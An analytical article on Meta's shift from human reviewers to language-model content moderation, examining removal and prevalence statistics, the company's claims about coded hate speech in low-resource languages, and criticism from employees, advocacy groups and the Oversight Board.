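Since the change, Meta's software has concentrated on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, which in practice include much hateful speech, the company more often waits for a report. Meta said it made the change because it was deleting too many harmless posts. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, when the company removed millions of items a day, may have been mistakes. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many errors, and it required more certainty before removing content. By its own count, it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. It gave no such figure for other countries.

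Removals fell immediately as a result. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful items in the first three months of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018. Human Rights Myanmar compared Meta's global figures for the second half of 2024 with those for the second half of 2025. The third and sixth rows of the table are derived from the rows above them.

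| Facebook, worldwide | July to December 2024 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals for hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share that Facebook found before a user reported it | 95% | 66–74% |
| Removals after a user report | about 0.6 million | about 0.7 to 0.9 million |
| Removals for violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Share that Facebook found before a user reported it | 98% | 71–81% |
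| Removals after a user report | about 0.2 million | about 0.3 to 0.4 million |

Removals that followed a user's report rose slightly, so the overall drop in removals was entirely in posts that Facebook used to find by itself. User reports are a poor way to catch coded language, because only people who understand it can report it.

### Why removals don't measure hate

The number of removals depends on how much hate people post, how hard a company looks for it and what it counts as hateful, so the figures do not show that Facebook had 9.7 million more hateful posts in late 2025. Suppose users write 20 million hateful posts in each of two periods. If Facebook finds 60% of them in the first and 12% in the second, removals drop from 12 million to 2.4 million although the amount of hate is unchanged. Meta's *Content actioned* explains that one crude spam attack can add 10 million removals without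 any improvement in detection. The count also includes posts that Meta covered with a warning instead of deleting.

Meta prefers a measure called prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to material that breaks its rules. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) describes how the company samples what people saw on Facebook and sends it to reviewers in different languages and regions. In the third quarter of 2020, the reviewers found hate speech in about 0.1% of views. Meta says prevalence has stayed low since the 2025 change.

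The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian group, finds this hard to believe. Its *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that if removals fell by 79% and prevalence barely moved, either Meta had been deleting huge numbers of posts that nobody would have seen, or its measure misses much of the hate. The first explanation is possible, because Meta counts removals by post and prevalence by view. A drop in mistaken removals also explains some of the fall, but only one or two in ten removals were mistaken, so it can't explain most of it.

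The second explanation is also worth taking seriously, because prevalence depends on what the people labelling the sample recognize. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published late that year, attributes a rise in the prevalence of bullying on Facebook largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organized their work. If better training can raise the figure, reviewers who don't know a code will lower it by missing posts that use it.

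A global average can also hide a sharp rise in hateful content in one country. If a country accounts for one in every thousand views, and hateful content there rises from 0.1% of views to 1%, global prevalence rises by 0.0009 percentage points. That is too small to show in a figure that Meta rounds to hundredths of a percent.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found in June 2026 that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This is better evidence of a rise in hate speech than the fall in removals, though the number of hateful comments can rise without their share of views rising. Meta denies that its 2025 policy changes caused a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic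 content*.

Future prevalence figures may be harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with the next reports. If similar models both filter posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, coded hate speech that the models don't recognize will stay online and go uncounted.

### "98% of people online"

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to switch only where the systems consistently beat its current methods, and to keep people in charge of the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

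In its announcement, Meta says the systems work in languages "spoken by 98% of people online", compared with around 80 languages before, and can adapt to "rapidly changing and regionally specific code words", emoji meanings and slang.

Meta's first claim is that it covers the languages spoken by 98% of people online. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, misread this in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* as 98% of the languages that people online speak. If 900 of 1,000 people online spoke one language, 80 spoke another, and the last 20 each spoke a different one, covering the two biggest languages would reach 98% of the people but only 2 of the 22 languages, or 9%. The real distribution is less extreme, but most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have few speakers, so Meta could probably reach its 98% with a few hundred.

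If about 6 billion people are online, the other 2% is around 120 million people, more than twice the population of Myanmar. The number who use an uncovered language could be larger, depending on how Meta counts people who speak several languages. A Quechua speaker who also knows Spanish might be counted as covered, even if the system can't read that person's Quechua posts.

Meta has not said which languages it added. Covering a language also does not guarantee good decisions in it, since Facebook already had an Amharic classifier when the posts about Meareg Amare appeared.

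### The results Meta published

Meta supported its announcement with these results from early tests:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts to trick people into giving away login details | Found 5,000 a day that no review team had caught |
| Fake accounts of famous people | Cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80% |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as much as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
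| Stolen accounts | Stopped a takeover after noticing a new location, a new password and edits to the profile |
| Scam advertisements | Recognized a fake shop site, and in wider tests cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7% |

These results are good evidence that the systems can find things that people miss, but none of them concerns hate speech. A companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), repeats the claim about code words, but its example of the "nuances" that the systems had found is again the fake shop. The system detected a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address, all of which were on the page it checked, whereas nothing in the Burmese posts that used "west gate" showed what the term meant.

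Later results have the same gap. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. This is an improvement, but a system can recognize nudity without knowing local history, because it looks much the same in every country.

### How a language model applies a written policy

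A conventional classifier never sees the rules, so if the company changes one, people have to label posts again. A language model can work from the rule itself. Meta began by training models on its Community Standards, and it hasn't published the details of its current system, but policy-based moderation generally works like this:

1. The system gives the model the relevant rule with its definitions and exceptions, the post, and sometimes context such as the comment it answers.
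2. The model interprets the post. In a Tigrinya sentence, for example, it has to identify which people the writer means and what the writer calls them.
3. It compares this with the rule. If the rule forbids comparing an ethnic group to vermin, the model checks for an ethnic group and for the comparison.
4. It considers the exceptions, such as quoting an insult to condemn it.
5. It returns a decision, often with a reason and a level of confidence. The system then removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a person.

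The model doesn't necessarily work through these steps in order, and the reason it gives may not be what produced its decision.

Replacing reviewers with language models could help a great deal with low-resource languages. Meta needs to write a rule only once, and a model that reads Tigrinya can apply it to Tigrinya posts without needing thousands of labelled examples. Models can also handle a sudden surge of posts. When war broke out in Ethiopia, Facebook would have had to hire and train more reviewers to do this, whereas a company can run more copies of a model within hours.

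But the model has to interpret a post before it can compare it with a rule. It can recognize a code only if the code's second meaning appears in its training text, its instructions or the context supplied with the post.

| Post | Where the model could find the meaning | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya sentence that openly calls an ethnic group vermin | In the words themselves | Caught, if the model reads Tigrinya well |
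| "Finish the work" in a Kinyarwanda post about Tutsi | In histories of the genocide | Possibly caught |
| Code that appeared last month | Nowhere, unless other comments give it away | Missed |
| The same code, after a specialist adds a note to the instructions | In the note | Often caught, with some innocent uses |

The last row is the most promising and may be what Meta means by adapting rapidly. A sentence added to a model's instructions could apply to every post the same day, while Ethiopian moderators sometimes waited months for guidance. But Meta plans to use fewer of the contractors whose moderators used to notice new terms.

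Meta's system could make missed codes harder to discover. By early 2025, its language models were already removing posts from review queues when they classified them, with high confidence, as breaking no rule. A model that doesn't recognize a code may classify the post as harmless with high confidence, in which case no reviewer sees it.

The models have also learned from earlier human decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. This training passes on experienced reviewers' knowledge of local speech, but it can also pass on their mistakes. Croatian-speaking reviewers left up the Knin cartoon about 40 times, and a model that learned from those decisions would probably leave it up too. Meta tests new systems by comparing them with its most experienced reviewers, so the test won't reveal mistakes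 that both make.

### The rollout and its critics

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, says that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. It had used Google's Gemini for this work but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The Financial Times expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost was the motive and cites better quality.

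In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often took down legitimate posts (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their staff, and said that users now had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed.

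Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both sides could be right, because an average mostly reflects the languages with the most posts. In this invented example, the total number of mistakes falls by exactly 13% while mistakes in small languages triple:

| Posts (invented figures) | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by language models |
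|---|---|---|
| In large languages | 980 | 810 |
| In small languages | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The employees can see such errors, but they are anonymous, gave no error rates, and may judge the system harshly because it replaced their colleagues. Meta has the error rates but has not broken them down by language. Its figures also don't separate hate speech from scams or nudity, where the systems may have improved most.

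Meta publishes a general figure for precision, the share of its removals that were correct. It averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers recheck a sample of removed posts in "multiple languages", which it doesn't name. The figure combines decisions by people, older classifiers and language models. It also doesn't count hateful posts that stayed up, so a system that missed all coded hate could still score well.

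Another count does suggest a growing problem with removals. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But more people may have learned of the group and reported their cases to it, and the count doesn't show which takedowns were mistakes or which were made by a language model.

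Critics fear that the cuts will lead to a repeat of earlier disasters in South Asia. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the international internet rights network APC, cites the 2018 anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka, when Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala. In a 2024 test in India, Meta approved 14 of 22 advertisements in five languages that contained abuse of Muslims or calls to kill them. It approved three more after small changes.

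These failures are a good reason to doubt Meta's assurances, but they happened under the old system of reviewers and classifiers, so they don't show that language models will do worse. Two people could never have kept up with a country's posts, and a model that reads Sinhala might well have caught the open incitement. APC's argument is stronger on the loss of staff who know the region, because open incitement is only part of the problem.

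### The Oversight Board and the missing evidence

The Oversight Board has taken a position between Meta and these critics. Responding to the March announcement, Aswad and colleagues hoped the new systems would reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better, spare people from viewing horrific material and improve moderation in low-resource languages. They also warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and that mistakes during a fast-moving crisis could be disastrous. They urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

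On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced a study of how companies can use language models for moderation while respecting human rights. According to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the study will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The Board also asked the public for research on low-resource languages and for ways to audit such systems. With its access, the Board could produce the first informed outside account of how Meta's system works, but confidentiality may limit how much of the evidence it can publish.

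To support the claim about code words, Meta would need to test its systems on code words that appeared after the systems were trained. The test should use random samples of posts, so that innocent uses of the words are as common as they are on the platform. People from the region who don't work for Meta should choose the words and label the posts. For comparison, reviewers from the same country should judge the same posts under normal working conditions. Meta should then publish the results for each language, reporting coded and open hate separately.

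The test should also record how many days passed between the first known hateful use of each word and the day the system began to catch it reliably. This would show whether the word "rapidly" in Meta's claim is accurate. A system that catches a new code after two days might help during a crisis, but six months would have been too late for Meareg Amare, whose killers came 25 days after the first post. Meta could publish the scores and dates without naming the words, to avoid spreading new codes.
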